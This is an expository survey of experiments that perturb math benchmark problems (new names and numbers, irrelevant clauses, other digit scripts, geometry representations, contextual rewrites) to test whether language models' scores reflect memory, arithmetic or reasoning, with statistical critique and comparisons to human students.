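| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 89.1% | 84.9% | 82.1% |
| Mathstral-7B | 80% | 81.0% | 77.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74% | 75.6% | 75.5% | 74.6% |

Changing only the names did almost no harm, and five of the six models scored slightly higher. New numbers lowered scores by about 2 points on average, and changing both lowered them by about 5. The combined drop is oddly large. Phi-3-medium lost nothing with new numbers and gained with new names, yet it lost 6.5 points when both changed. If the new numbers only made the arithmetic harder, they should lower scores as much with the old names as with new ones. Perhaps models could recognise a familiar problem from either the old names or the old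 numbers, or perhaps the test sets drew somewhat different numbers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made some problems longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. A harder version lowers the price again after 25 minutes, making the answer $24, and the hardest also takes 25% off bills above $10, making it $18. Gemma2-9B's accuracy fell from 79.1% on the ordinary variants to 68.1% and then 41.8%, while o1-preview stayed above 92% on all three. The harder versions need more steps, so they test how models handle longer problems and provide little evidence about the effect of form.

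From these results and a further test with irrelevant clauses, Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current models were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and were copying steps from their training data. Their data fit this hypothesis for the small models, but arithmetic slips, memory of the original questions and, for some models, chance could also explain the data. The scores of GPT-4o and o1-mini hardly changed with new names and numbers, so those results give the hypothesis almost no support.

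### How much of the drop could be chance

The paper treats the variation among the 50 sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points, although only names and numbers had changed. But each set has only 100 questions. If a model solves 79.1% of questions and its answers are independent, chance alone gives a standard deviation of

√(0.791 × 0.209 / 100) = 4.1 points

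The observed standard deviation was 3.0 points. It is probably lower because Gemma2-9B nearly always solves some templates and nearly always fails others, and those templates add little variation. With this standard deviation, the best and worst of 50 sets should differ by about 13 points.

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 blog post from the machine-learning conference ICLR, made the same general point and recommended reporting confidence intervals. On 100 questions, a score of 87% has a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 92%, which just includes Gemma2-9B's average on the variants.

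Mirzadeh and colleagues ran a significance test and found p < 0.001 for most of the models they show. But they compared the average of the 50 variant sets with the original score as if the original score had no error. By the same test, o1-mini was significantly better on the variants. The ICLR Blogposts analysis used a test that allows for error in both scores. Three of the 25 models were significantly worse on the variants, one was significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. The analysis also found weak evidence of an overall decline when seven models from separate families were tested as a group (p = 0.047 with the largest model in each family and 0.078 with the smallest).

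Two of the four significant results probably come from mistakes in the original paper. Its results table gives identical variant scores for the base and instruction-tuned versions of several models, including Gemma-7B and Llama 3 8B. It shows base Gemma-7B falling from 50% to 25.6% and base Llama 3 8B rising from 61% to 74.6%. When Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran both again, Gemma-7B went from 48.0% to 47.7%, and Llama 3 8B fell from 55.0% to 47.4%.

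Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the open models and used the fact that every variant has a matching original. Their method, a mixed model, is a kind of regression that they fitted separately to each language model's answers:

log-odds of a correct answer = average + template difficulty + variant effect

The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Each template has its own difficulty, which applies to the original and all 50 variants. The variant effect is zero for the originals and the same number for every variant. If a language model fails every version of a template, the regression attributes this to the template's difficulty, not to the variant effect.

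To estimate the margin of error, the researchers refitted the regression 2,000 times, each time on 100 templates drawn at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed. They counted an effect as significant if fewer than 2.5% of the fits gave it the opposite sign.

Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the variants, and none did significantly better. But 20 tests at the 5% level would produce about one false positive on average even if the variants made no difference. After a correction for this, only Phi-2's drop in accuracy, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant.

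The other models' scores may also have dropped. In the rerun, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average score fell by 5.3 points. A loss of that size is hard to confirm in a single model with only 100 original questions. But the 19 losses are not independent evidence, because every model answered the same originals. If those questions happen to have easy numbers, all the models will do worse on the variants.

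### Larger numbers in the variants

The original questions do seem to have easier numbers. In Sophie's template, the number of bouncy balls runs from 85 to 200 and the total from 100 to 500, so the template can't produce the original question, which has 14 balls and 62 toys. The ICLR Blogposts analysis pointed this out and estimated the effect by testing two models on plain additions. Phi-3.5-mini would get all three operations right 86.6% of the time with more realistic ranges and 82.1% with the published ones. This 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost across the benchmark. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points. The estimate covers only one template, so it shows that larger numbers could lower scores but doesn't establish how much they did so across the benchmark.

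Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that arithmetic was not the cause. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9B's written solutions and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% correct on the variants. But small differences add up over several steps. At those rates, a solution with four equations would have all four correct 95.7% of the time on GSM8K and 93.4% on the variants. The 2.3-point difference would account for more than a quarter of the model's 7.9-point drop. Their argument is stronger for the longest problems, where 97.1% of the equations were still correct but accuracy was only 41.8%.

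Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in all the questions and confirmed that those in the variants are larger. They gave each question a number load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. Sophie's question contains 31, 8, 9 and 62, for a load of 5.1. One of its variants, about a woman called Valeria, contains 71, 47, 30 and 238, for a load of 7.4. In Phi-2's results, each extra unit of load multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.76, so going from Sophie's question to Valeria's would cut the odds almost in half.

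With number load added to the regression, the variant effect stayed significant in four of the eight models. Large numbers did not necessarily cause the whole drop in the other four. For Gemma-2B, the effect lost significance even though the ratio of the odds of a correct answer on variants to the odds on originals rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, where 1 would mean no variant effect. For Phi-3.5-mini, the ratio rose further, from 0.33 to 0.59.

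Having a computer do the arithmetic is a more direct test. When Phi-2 had to write a short Python function instead of a worked solution, it scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants. In a second code format, it scored 66.0% and 63.8%. The 20-point drop disappeared, which suggests that Phi-2 could usually work out which operations to perform but then made mistakes in the arithmetic.

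The results for Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B are harder to explain. Number load had no significant effect on either model with the original prompt, and the variants had a significant effect only with that prompt. When the prompt included solved examples in a more structured layout, both models scored within 1 point of their accuracy on the original questions when answering the variants. Długosz and colleagues suggest that these two models relied on patterns learned in training. But the researchers had picked all eight models for their large drops, and such selection makes a smaller drop likely on any retest.

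All 20 models have 27 billion parameters or fewer, and none is recent. Ran and colleagues used newer models in their environmental-science experiment, and changing the numbers made no significant difference.

### The irrelevant-clause test

The largest drops in accuracy in *GSM-Symbolic* came from adding a clause meant to be irrelevant to the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

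With such clauses added, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4% and Phi-3-mini's from 80.7% to 18.0%. The ICLR Blogposts analysis found that all 25 models scored significantly worse than on the original questions, so chance can't explain the drops. The dispute is over whether the clauses were really irrelevant.

Some of the wrong answers were probably real mistakes. In one question, Liam buys school supplies at current prices, and the task is to work out his bill today. The question also mentions that, because of inflation, prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291, which is plainly a mistake. Another question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini counted only the food that was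 kept and answered $39. A person might do the same, because the wording makes the donation sound like a condition.

Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models a question containing an irrelevant clause, preceded by eight solved versions of the same question without the clause. A model that simply copied the steps would ignore the clause and get the right answer. Phi-3-medium barely improved, from 29.4% to 30.2%, while the much weaker Gemma-2B went from 4.7% to 48.3%. This result fits poorly with the idea that the models copy patterns, since the stronger model apparently kept trying to use the clause.

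A 2026 replication tested whether ambiguity could explain the losses. Apple had not released its questions, so the replicators had Claude Opus 4.6 write a new clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic variants, of which 945 were usable. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On the unfiltered questions, the drop was almost the same as in the original experiment.

They then had GPT-5.5 judge whether each clause could reasonably affect the answer. It rejected, for example, a clause saying that three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. It accepted one saying that four of the boys were siblings of some of the girls. Only 117 of the 945 questions passed this check. On those, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

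A sample of 117 is large enough to rule out a 30-point drop on clauses of this kind, but not a drop of a few points. The weaker part of the experiment is how the clauses were selected. GPT-5.5 accepted 12% of them and a second judge, Claude Opus, accepted 36%, with poor agreement between the two (a kappa of 0.32). The drop was indistinguishable from zero with either judge's selection, but both judges are language models. If models share a tendency to treat stray details as important, a model judge will label those details ambiguous and remove the questions that would have revealed the weakness.

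The replication shows that ambiguous clauses can reduce accuracy as much as Apple reported, and that current models can ignore clearly irrelevant clauses. It can't show how many of Apple's clauses were ambiguous. Giving the questions to people would help identify them, because if a clause misleads most careful readers, a model's error on it is poor evidence about the model.

### Competition problems with new names and new parameters

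School problems are now too easy to test the strongest models. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) instead uses problems from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. Its dataset, PutnamGAP, has five variants of each of the contest's 1,051 problems from 1938 to 2024.

Four of the variants only rename the letters, so the mathematics and the answer stay the same. If a volume formula contains r and h, the first variant replaces them with "radius" and "altitude", the second with unrelated words such as "monument" and "daybreak", the third with misleading mathematical terms, and the fourth with random strings such as "qzxwvtnp".

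The fifth variant changes the problem's parameters and its answer but is meant to keep the solution method. Hao and colleagues illustrate this with a simple problem from MATH. The original asks for the smallest positive n such that 617n and 943n leave the same remainder when divided by 18, and the answer is 9. The new version uses 73n, 293n and 24, and the answer is 6. In both, the solver subtracts, reduces the result and looks for common factors.

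The table shows five of the 18 models they tested.

| Model | Original | Descriptive names | Random strings | New parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 75.2% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 59.0% | 55.2% | 45.5% |
| o3 | 51.5% | 52.8% | 46.8% | 38.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | 23.0% | 21.4% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 6.3% | 4.7% | 3.0% |

o3 scored 4.7 points lower with random strings and 12.9 points lower with new parameters. On a sample of 100 problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a more recent model, scored 11.8 points lower with random strings and 23.7 points lower with new parameters, although missing or ungraded responses reduced the comparisons to 85 and 76 problems, respectively.

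Comparing the two kinds of renaming helps test whether a model relies on memory. Descriptive names change the published text as much as random strings do, so if o3 had depended on recognising that text, both should have lowered its score. Instead, it scored 6 points higher with descriptive names than with random strings. Unhelpful names seem to cause the difficulty, perhaps because a long, meaningless string is harder to keep track of through a long solution. This sensitivity to form is real, but small for most models.

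The larger drop is harder to interpret because new parameters can make a problem harder. The paper's main example is about a buoy. The original answer is a simple ratio, (2/5)√5. In the new version, the solver has to find the positive root of

15x³ − 32x² + 96x − 128 = 0

which is about 1.552. The five steps of the plan are the same, but the algebra is clearly worse.

To check how common this was, Hao and colleagues had a language model compare the difficulty of the two problems in each pair, without telling it which was the original. It rated the new version harder in 487 pairs, easier in 27 and equally hard in 537. On the equally hard pairs, new parameters lowered average accuracy by 3.4 points, from 21.5% to 18.1%. The average drop over the full set was 10 points, which implies a drop of about 17 on the remaining pairs. The equally hard pairs had less room to fall because they started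 from lower accuracy, but extra difficulty still seems to account for much of the overall drop.

The most damaging kind of renaming lowered scores by 2.0 points on the same 537 pairs. New parameters therefore did more harm than new names even when the problems seemed equally hard, but the difference was only 1.4 points. The paper concludes that models' main weakness is carrying a plan over to a changed problem, and this difference supports that conclusion much less strongly than the headline figures do.

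### Whether the two drops have different causes

Hao and colleagues argue that the two drops also differ in kind. They first compared the wording of solutions, measuring the similarity of two texts as the number of distinct words the texts share divided by the number that appear in either. They took problems that a model had solved in the original form and translated its solutions to the renamed versions back into the original letters. When a model failed the renamed problem, its solution resembled its original solution less than when it succeeded, by an average of 0.75 standard deviations. When they compared the model's solutions with an expert's instead, the difference was only 0.23 standard deviations.

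For new parameters, the corresponding difference from the expert's solution was 0.35. Hao and colleagues conclude that renaming makes a model depart from its own earlier approach, while new parameters make it depart from the correct plan. The evidence for this contrast is incomplete, because they could not compare a model's solution with its own earlier one once new parameters had changed the mathematics. Only the 0.23 and the 0.35 are comparable. A failed solution would also be expected to look less like a successful one whatever caused the failure, since any error changes the text.

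Their second test was an experiment in which four models received problems they had solved in the original form but failed in a variant. Some prompts contained only the variant, and others also included an expert's solution up to about the first equation.

| Type of variant | Variant alone | With expert's opening |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed | 24% solved | 40% solved |
| New parameters | 16% solved | 23% solved |

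The opening helped significantly on the renamed problems but not on those with new parameters (p = 0.078). The experiment had more than 400 renamed cases and only about 120 with new parameters, so it was much less able to detect an improvement in the second group. Where the opening changed the result, it helped about 3.2 times as often as it hurt on renamed problems and 2.5 times as often on those with new parameters. These ratios are close, and although the result suggests that a hint helps more after renaming, it doesn't establish that the two changes cause different kinds of failure.

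With no help (the first column), the models solved about a quarter of the renamed problems that they had just failed, so many of those failures were due to chance. Chance also affects the paper's flip rates. Across all 18 models, 30% of the problems solved in the original form were failed with descriptive names, although accuracy hardly changed. With new parameters, the flip rate was 57%. The 30% is a rough estimate of how many answers would have changed anyway, so the effect of the new parameters is closer to 27 percentage points than to 57.

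### Benchmarks made of unseen questions

*Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions* (2025) introduced RV-Bench, which uses small programs to generate questions that keep the background of existing benchmark problems and combine new values at random. Besides accuracy, it measures how consistently a model answers groups of variants, and how often it gets the original right without mastering the variants. Consistency scores were generally lower than accuracy. As with all-forms accuracy, this gap would appear even if every variant were equally hard, so it isn't a sign of weakness on its own.

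The paper reports no significant increase in computational errors on the new values. If that holds across the models, harder arithmetic is less likely to explain their losses than it was to explain Phi-2's. In the published version, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested more than 30 models on over 1,000 questions and found that they did better on familiar problems than on unseen ones. Letting models use more computation while answering improved their performance on related problems, which suggests that part of the gap came from too little computation rather than a lack of ability.

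GSM1k replaced GSM8K's problems with entirely new ones instead of varying them, which makes it the cleanest design for testing memorization if the two sets are equally hard. MATH-Perturb, from 2025, divides its changes to MATH problems into easy ones, which alter the surface, and hard ones, which alter the structure. As Hao and colleagues point out, the hard variants are not equivalent to the originals, so a drop in scores on them combines the effect of difficulty with the effect of the change.

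### Which explanations each design can exclude

A model's accuracy could drop on the changed problems because it had memorized the originals, because the new arithmetic is harder, because the changed problems need a different method of solution, or because the model is sensitive to the form of a problem. No design rules out all of these explanations.

| Change to the problem | Memory | Arithmetic | Method | Form |
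|---|---|---|---|---|
| New names, same numbers | Possible | Excluded | Excluded | Possible |
| Random strings compared with descriptive names | Unlikely | Excluded | Excluded | Possible |
| New numbers in a template | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Excluded |
| New numbers, with a program doing the sums | Possible | Excluded | Unlikely | Excluded |
| New parameters in a competition problem | Possible | Possible | Possible | Excluded |
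| New problems of matched difficulty | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Excluded |

The table leaves out the irrelevant-clause test because the main alternative explanation for its results is different. A model may have interpreted the question in a reasonable way that its author didn't intend.

The most famous design puts new numbers into a template but keeps the wording and the type of answer the same, so it doesn't measure sensitivity to form. The drops in *GSM-Symbolic* are therefore not format gaps. A mixture of arithmetic and memory explains them better, in proportions that seem to differ from model to model. Changing the names does isolate form. The results show no loss on school problems, and a loss of a few points on Putnam problems when the new names are meaningless.

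An evaluator can often tell from a wrong answer whether a model recalled a memorized answer or made an arithmetic mistake. For example, the correct answer to Valeria's question is 90. A model that replies 14 has probably recalled the answer to Sophie's question, while one that replies 80 has more likely added or subtracted incorrectly.

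## Experiments that change the notation or the setting

Some changes go beyond rewording and turn a word problem into an equation, a triangle into a set of vectors, or a competition problem into a story about drones. Models often score much lower after such changes. People often do too, and the new version often requires mathematics that the original did not.

### People also depend on the form

Koedinger and Nathan (2004), in *The Real Story Behind Story Problems*, gave high-school algebra students problems in three forms. In one story, a waiter multiplies his hourly wage by the 6 hours he worked, adds $66 in tips and finds that he earned $81.90. The "word equation" describes the same operations without the waiter: multiplying some number by 6 and adding 66 gives 81.9. The third form is the equation x × 6 + 66 = 81.90.

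| Form | 76 students | 171 students |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 66% | 70% |
| Word equation | 62% | 61% |
| Equation | 43% | 42% |

Most of the 67 high-school teachers in an earlier survey had expected the stories to be harder. Students left 26% of the equations blank, compared with 8% of the problems in words. The stories also prompted better methods. When students had to find a starting value such as the wage, they worked backwards (subtracting the tips and dividing by the hours) on half of the stories but only 13% of the equations. FORRT's *The Real Story Behind Story Problems*, an entry in a replication database, lists one later replication, which succeeded.

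Stating a problem as a story instead of an equation helps students on simple problems but hurts them on harder ones. Koedinger, Alibali and Nathan (2008), in *Trade-Offs Between Grounded and Abstract Representations*, tested 153 students in college algebra courses. In one story, a mother keeps $64 of a lottery prize and divides the rest among her three sons, who get $20.50 each. About 83% of the students found the prize, but only 23% solved (X − 64) ÷ 3 = 20.50. In a harder story, a shopper pays $38.24 for jeans after a 15% discount. Only 4% found the original price, while 29% solved X − 0.15X = 38.24. The equation was easier even for 65 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University, whose mathematics SAT scores averaged 719 out of 800. Of these, 63% solved the jeans story and 75% solved the equation.

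The two gaps have different causes. The jeans equation makes the problem easier by showing that the discount is 15% of the unknown original price, which students given the story have to work out. The lottery equation provides little help of this kind and uses a layout that students rarely see. The same students did as well on equations in a more familiar layout, such as 6X + 46 = 65.50, as on the matching stories (79% and 76%).

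Younger children show even larger effects. In a 1983 experiment that Koedinger and Nathan describe, nursery-school children saw five birds and three worms. Only 17% could say how many more birds than worms there were, but 83% could say how many birds wouldn't get a worm. Psychologists in the 1970s and 1980s, among them Herbert Simon and John Hayes, studied problems with the same structure but different descriptions, which they called isomorphs. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, which Koedinger and colleagues cite as a case where different presentations led to different rates of success.

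When a solver does worse on one form of a problem than on another, the solver lacks something the harder form requires, and the errors can help identify what that is. The gap doesn't prove a lack of understanding, because by that standard hardly anyone would understand algebra. This only partly defends language models, since many of these students were beginners and practice seems to narrow the gap. In a 1982 study, well-prepared college students made errors on 7% of word problems and 4% of equations, which was not a reliable difference. Those students are a better comparison for a model that does well in competitions.

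Koedinger and Nathan also give two reasons why one form of a problem can be harder than another. Sometimes one form requires the same work as the other plus an extra step, so it is at least as hard for any solver. In other cases, each form requires some knowledge that the other does not, and which is harder depends on what the solver has practiced. The experiments on models include both kinds of case.

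### Calculations in other digits

Writing 1,729 as १७२९, in the digits used with Hindi, changes only its appearance, because each digit has one counterpart and its position means the same thing. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) wrote 336 arithmetic problems in the usual digits and in 20 other scripts, keeping the instructions in English. The accuracy of four large models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B) fell by an average of about 66% to 87%.

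When the models only had to convert numbers to ordinary digits, their average accuracy was between 77% and 92%, and Claude made no errors in 18 of the 20 scripts. They could also calculate, but they often failed when a problem required both. Reddy and colleagues did not test prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning. Such prompts might remove much of the gap, because a model that first converted the problem to ordinary digits would then have a familiar calculation to do.

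The most helpful prompt tested gave instructions in a language that uses the script, along with a table matching its digits to the usual ones. In a regression that left out Gemini and the five hardest scripts, this prompt multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.8. Using Hindi digits divided the odds by about 7 and Tamil digits by about 30, so by this measure the prompt recovered only a small part of the loss.

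Reddy and colleagues also kept the usual digits and changed the punctuation. An American would write one of the sums as 922,436.38 + 4,359, and many Europeans would write it as 922.436,38 + 4.359. The total is 926,795.38, but a reader who reads 4.359 as slightly more than four will get about 922,440.74. The comma in the first number shows which reading is right, so the solver has to make a small inference about the notation as well as add.

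Most of the models handled unusual punctuation fairly well when they could answer in any style. They did worse when the answer had to match the question's style, but two worked examples then raised accuracy by 20% to 60%, so much of the loss came from the rules for writing the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly even with American punctuation. It solved 78% of the original Putnam problems in the experiment by Hao and colleagues, so a fault in the setup seems more likely than an inability to add.

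### One triangle in three forms

*Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry* (Jawandhia, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses 158 problems from Indian school textbooks. Each problem appears in coordinate form, in vector form, and in Euclidean form, which describes lengths and angles in words. Gemini Pro helped write the variants, and mathematicians checked them.

One problem is to find the area of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12. The table shows one way to write it in each form, with coordinates and vectors chosen here for illustration.

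| Form | What the solver receives | Steps to the area |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Legs of 5 and 12 | ½ × 5 × 12 = 30 |
| Coordinate | Corners at (1, 2), (6, 2) and (1, 14) | Subtract to find the legs, 6 − 1 = 5 and 14 − 2 = 12. Then ½ × 5 × 12 = 30 |
| Vector | Corners at i + j + k, 4i + 5j + k and i + j + 13k | Subtract to find two sides, 3i + 4j and 12k. Their cross product is 48i − 36j, which has length √(48² + 36²) = 60. Half of that is 30 |

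The usual vector method takes 22 operations, with six subtractions to find the sides, nine operations for the cross product, and seven more to find its length and halve it. The Euclidean form takes two. If a model performed each operation correctly 99.5% of the time, it would get the Euclidean form right 99% of the time and the vector form 90%, so arithmetic slips alone could produce a gap of nine points. A solver can avoid most of this work by noticing that the two sides are perpendicular and have lengths 5 and 12, though noticing this also requires mathematical skill.

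The table below gives results for seven of the 11 models.

| Model | Euclidean | Coordinate | Vector | All-forms accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77% | 78% | 72% | 66.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 53% | 46% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 56% | 45% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 54% | 49% | 46.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 56% | 50% | 46.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32% | 21% | 23% | 12.0% |
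| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 14% | 13% | 4.4% |

Haiku's 14-point gap is the largest and is very unlikely to be due to chance. Haiku solved 25 problems in Euclidean form that it failed in vector form, and only four the other way round (p = 0.0001). Six of the 11 models did significantly worse in vector form than in Euclidean form, but only the results for Haiku and Gemini would remain significant after correcting for 11 tests. Llama's all-forms accuracy of 4.4% is less dramatic than it sounds, because it could not have exceeded the model's 13% accuracy on vectors.

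Jawandhia and colleagues tested whether vector problems were harder only because their text is longer and has more symbols. When they controlled for both factors in a regression, the form of the problem still had a significant effect for eight of the 11 models. However, they did not control for the number of steps in the solution, and they acknowledge that no experiment isolated this factor.

In a further test, six of the models first rewrote the problem in Euclidean form and then solved it. Gemini's accuracy on vector problems rose from 45% to 97%, and Jawandhia and colleagues conclude that the original failures came from sensitivity to the representation. However, accuracy also rose on the Euclidean problems, which needed no conversion, from 58% to 95% for Gemini and from 60% to 94% for Haiku. Most of the improvement must have come from something other than the conversion, perhaps the second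 pass over the problem or a difference in marking.

Two figures from the rewriting test suggest a problem with the marking. Haiku solved 91.8% of the problems in all three forms but gave the same answer in all three on only 74.1%. If all three answers to a problem are correct, they are the same, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first. Jawandhia and colleagues may have used a stricter text comparison for the second. The large gains on Euclidean problems also suggest that the original test understated how much school geometry these models could do.

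### Stories, equations and code

*Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* applied Koedinger and Nathan's three forms to language models, using 85 word problems from an older collection. In one, George rides out of town on a bus at 20 miles an hour and walks back at 3 miles an hour. The trip takes six hours, and the question is how far he went. The matching equation is

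x(1/20 + 1/3) = 6

and the solution is 360/23, or about 15.7 miles.

The equation already contains the main idea, dividing the distance by each speed and adding the two times. It also makes clear that the answer is the one-way distance of 15.7 miles, whereas "how far did he go" could just as well mean the round trip of 31.3 miles. A model that gave the longer distance would get the story wrong but might still solve the equation. Turning this story into an equation therefore takes mathematical work, unlike turning the equation into a word equation, which mostly changes the notation.

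In the basic condition, five models had to reply with only the final answer, such as 360/23, without writing any working. In the other condition, they wrote a Python program, which the researchers ran. Accuracy differed modestly between the forms in both conditions. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was larger with code. Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures with code came mainly from breaking the rules about what its output could contain.

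The paper's significance tests compare the code and no-code conditions within each form. Code made a significant difference on stories and equations but not on word equations, and all the effects were small (at most 0.073 on a scale from 0 to 1). Because none of these tests compares a story with its equation, the experiment is weak evidence about the size of the gap between forms, especially for models that may reason before answering.

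### Competition problems in realistic settings

*From Abstract to Contextual* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced ContextMATH, which puts problems from AIME and MATH-500 into realistic scenarios. These changes go further than the new stories of Kirtane and colleagues, which mostly kept a problem's conditions explicit. One set of variants keeps the original numbers and conditions. A harder set hides some of the conditions, so the solver has to work them out.

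One original problem, from AIME 2025, is to count the ordered triples of positive integers, each at most 3⁶ (729), whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷ (2,187). The answer is the remainder when that count is divided by 1,000. In the plain scenario, the integers become the outputs of three components in an energy system. In the harder version, they become the steps of three drones, and the solver has to work out that the limit is 729 because it is a power of 3 that allows 250 steps but not 2,000. Similarly, the solver has to work out that the required divisor is 2,187 because a total of 1,458 fails and 8,748 succeeds.

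The plain scenarios also require a model to translate words into mathematics, and the harder ones, with hidden conditions, require it to solve small problems as well. Cao and colleagues tested 61 models. On average, open models lost 13 points on the plain scenarios and 34 on the harder ones, while proprietary models lost 13 and 20. The table gives some of the results for AIME 2025.

| Model | Original | Plain scenario | Hidden conditions |
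|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.0% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.7% | 73.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3% | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| o3 | 76.7% | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.0% | 54.4% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.2% | 39.6% | 33.8% |

The proprietary models attempted each of the 30 problems once, so each problem is worth 3.3 points, and GPT-5's 10-point loss on the plain scenarios amounts to three problems. Over AIME 2024 and 2025, GPT-5 solved 54 of the 60 originals, 49 of the plain scenarios and 44 of the scenarios with hidden conditions. The open models, which had 16 attempts at each problem, also lost accuracy, and this consistency across models is stronger evidence than any single score.

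Some of the loss probably comes from faulty scenarios. Three experts reviewed every variant, but the drone problem, which the paper prints as its main example, still contains an error. Its steps "must remain below a certain threshold", which excludes 729, a value the original allows. Read literally, the problem has 873,422 triples instead of 885,735, so a model that followed the wording exactly would answer 422 instead of 735 and be marked wrong.

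To find out why models failed, Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the errors three models made on rewritten problems that the models had solved in their original form. GPT-5 attributed about 80% of the errors to setting up the wrong mathematics. In the paper's example, a gear's rotation time "must not exceed six rotations per minute". The intended condition is that each rotation takes at least 10 seconds, and DeepSeek-R1 missed it. But a time can't exceed a speed, so the reader has to guess what the sentence means. GPT-5's classification can't show whether a model misread a clear problem or the problem was badly worded.

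Setting up the problem correctly did not always lead to the right answer. When asked only to extract the mathematics, GPT-5 did so correctly 81.4% of the time, as judged by another model. Its accuracy on the problems it had extracted correctly was 82.7%. Splitting the task into two steps lowered Qwen3-8B's average score, from 53.9% when it solved the scenarios directly to 48.9% when it first extracted the mathematics and then solved the result.

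Even so, the losses are evidence against the claim that a high AIME score means a model can apply the same mathematics in practice, where someone usually has to set up the problem first.

### Recognizing a theorem in disguise

Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *TREAT*, tested whether models could name a known theorem from an unfamiliar formula. Their benchmark disguises the conditions in theorems by standard transformations. For instance, a ≤ b holds exactly when the smallest value of (b − a − s)², over all s ≥ 0, is zero. Applied to the familiar inequality between the geometric and arithmetic means, √(xy) ≤ (x + y)/2, this gives the statement that

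the minimum over s ≥ 0 of ((x + y)/2 − √(xy) − s)² is 0

A solver has to see that a minimum of zero means the difference is not negative, and then recall the inequality's name. So recognizing a disguised problem is itself mathematics, though often easy.

The main test used 160 theorems that all six models said they knew, with six disguised versions of each. GPT-5.4 Pro named the right theorem in 60.7% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 52.5% and GPT-OSS 120B in 11.2%. GPT-OSS mostly failed by declining to name any theorem, which it did in 87% of cases, while GPT-5.4 Pro named a wrong one in 18%. Among the larger groups of disguises, those based on minimizing a quantity were the hardest, with an average accuracy of 37.9%.

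When Qwen3 Coder 480B retried the items it had failed, its accuracy rose from 46.9% to 74.9%. Part of that gain may come from repairing malformed output, which made up a quarter of its original responses. A hint about the branch of mathematics raised accuracy to 77.5%. Only failed items received a second try, so scores could not fall. To check for guessing, Mazdarani and Toxtli also gave the models 960 invalid statements. With the same kind of hint, Qwen3 Coder did not name a theorem for any of them, but Gemma 3 27B named one for 329.

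These results suggest that models can know a theorem and still fail to recognize it in an unfamiliar formula. They don't show how much the unfamiliar form lowers accuracy, because knowing a theorem here means only that the model said it did and briefly described its content. Different theorems can also be logically equivalent, so equivalence alone doesn't determine which one a model should name. To measure the drop in accuracy, an evaluator would also have to show the models each theorem's standard formula without its name and score their answers the same way.

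## Experiments that ask for a proof as well as an answer

A model can give the right final answer without a valid argument for it, so several projects have graded the argument too. In early 2025, models scored near zero on these tests. By late 2026 the strongest models were proving research-level theorems, but a model's score still depended heavily on whether it had to give an answer, a written proof or a proof in Lean.

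### A right answer without an argument

One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks for all positive integers k such that

(C(n,0)ᵏ + C(n,1)ᵏ + … + C(n,n)ᵏ) / (n + 1)

is an integer for every positive integer n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n = 2 the sum is 2 + 2ᵏ, which is divisible by 3 when k is even and never when k is odd. A few more values of n suggest that every even k works, and this is the correct answer. Ruling out the odd values took one line. The hard part is proving that every even k works for every n, and a solver who guesses from the pattern can skip it.

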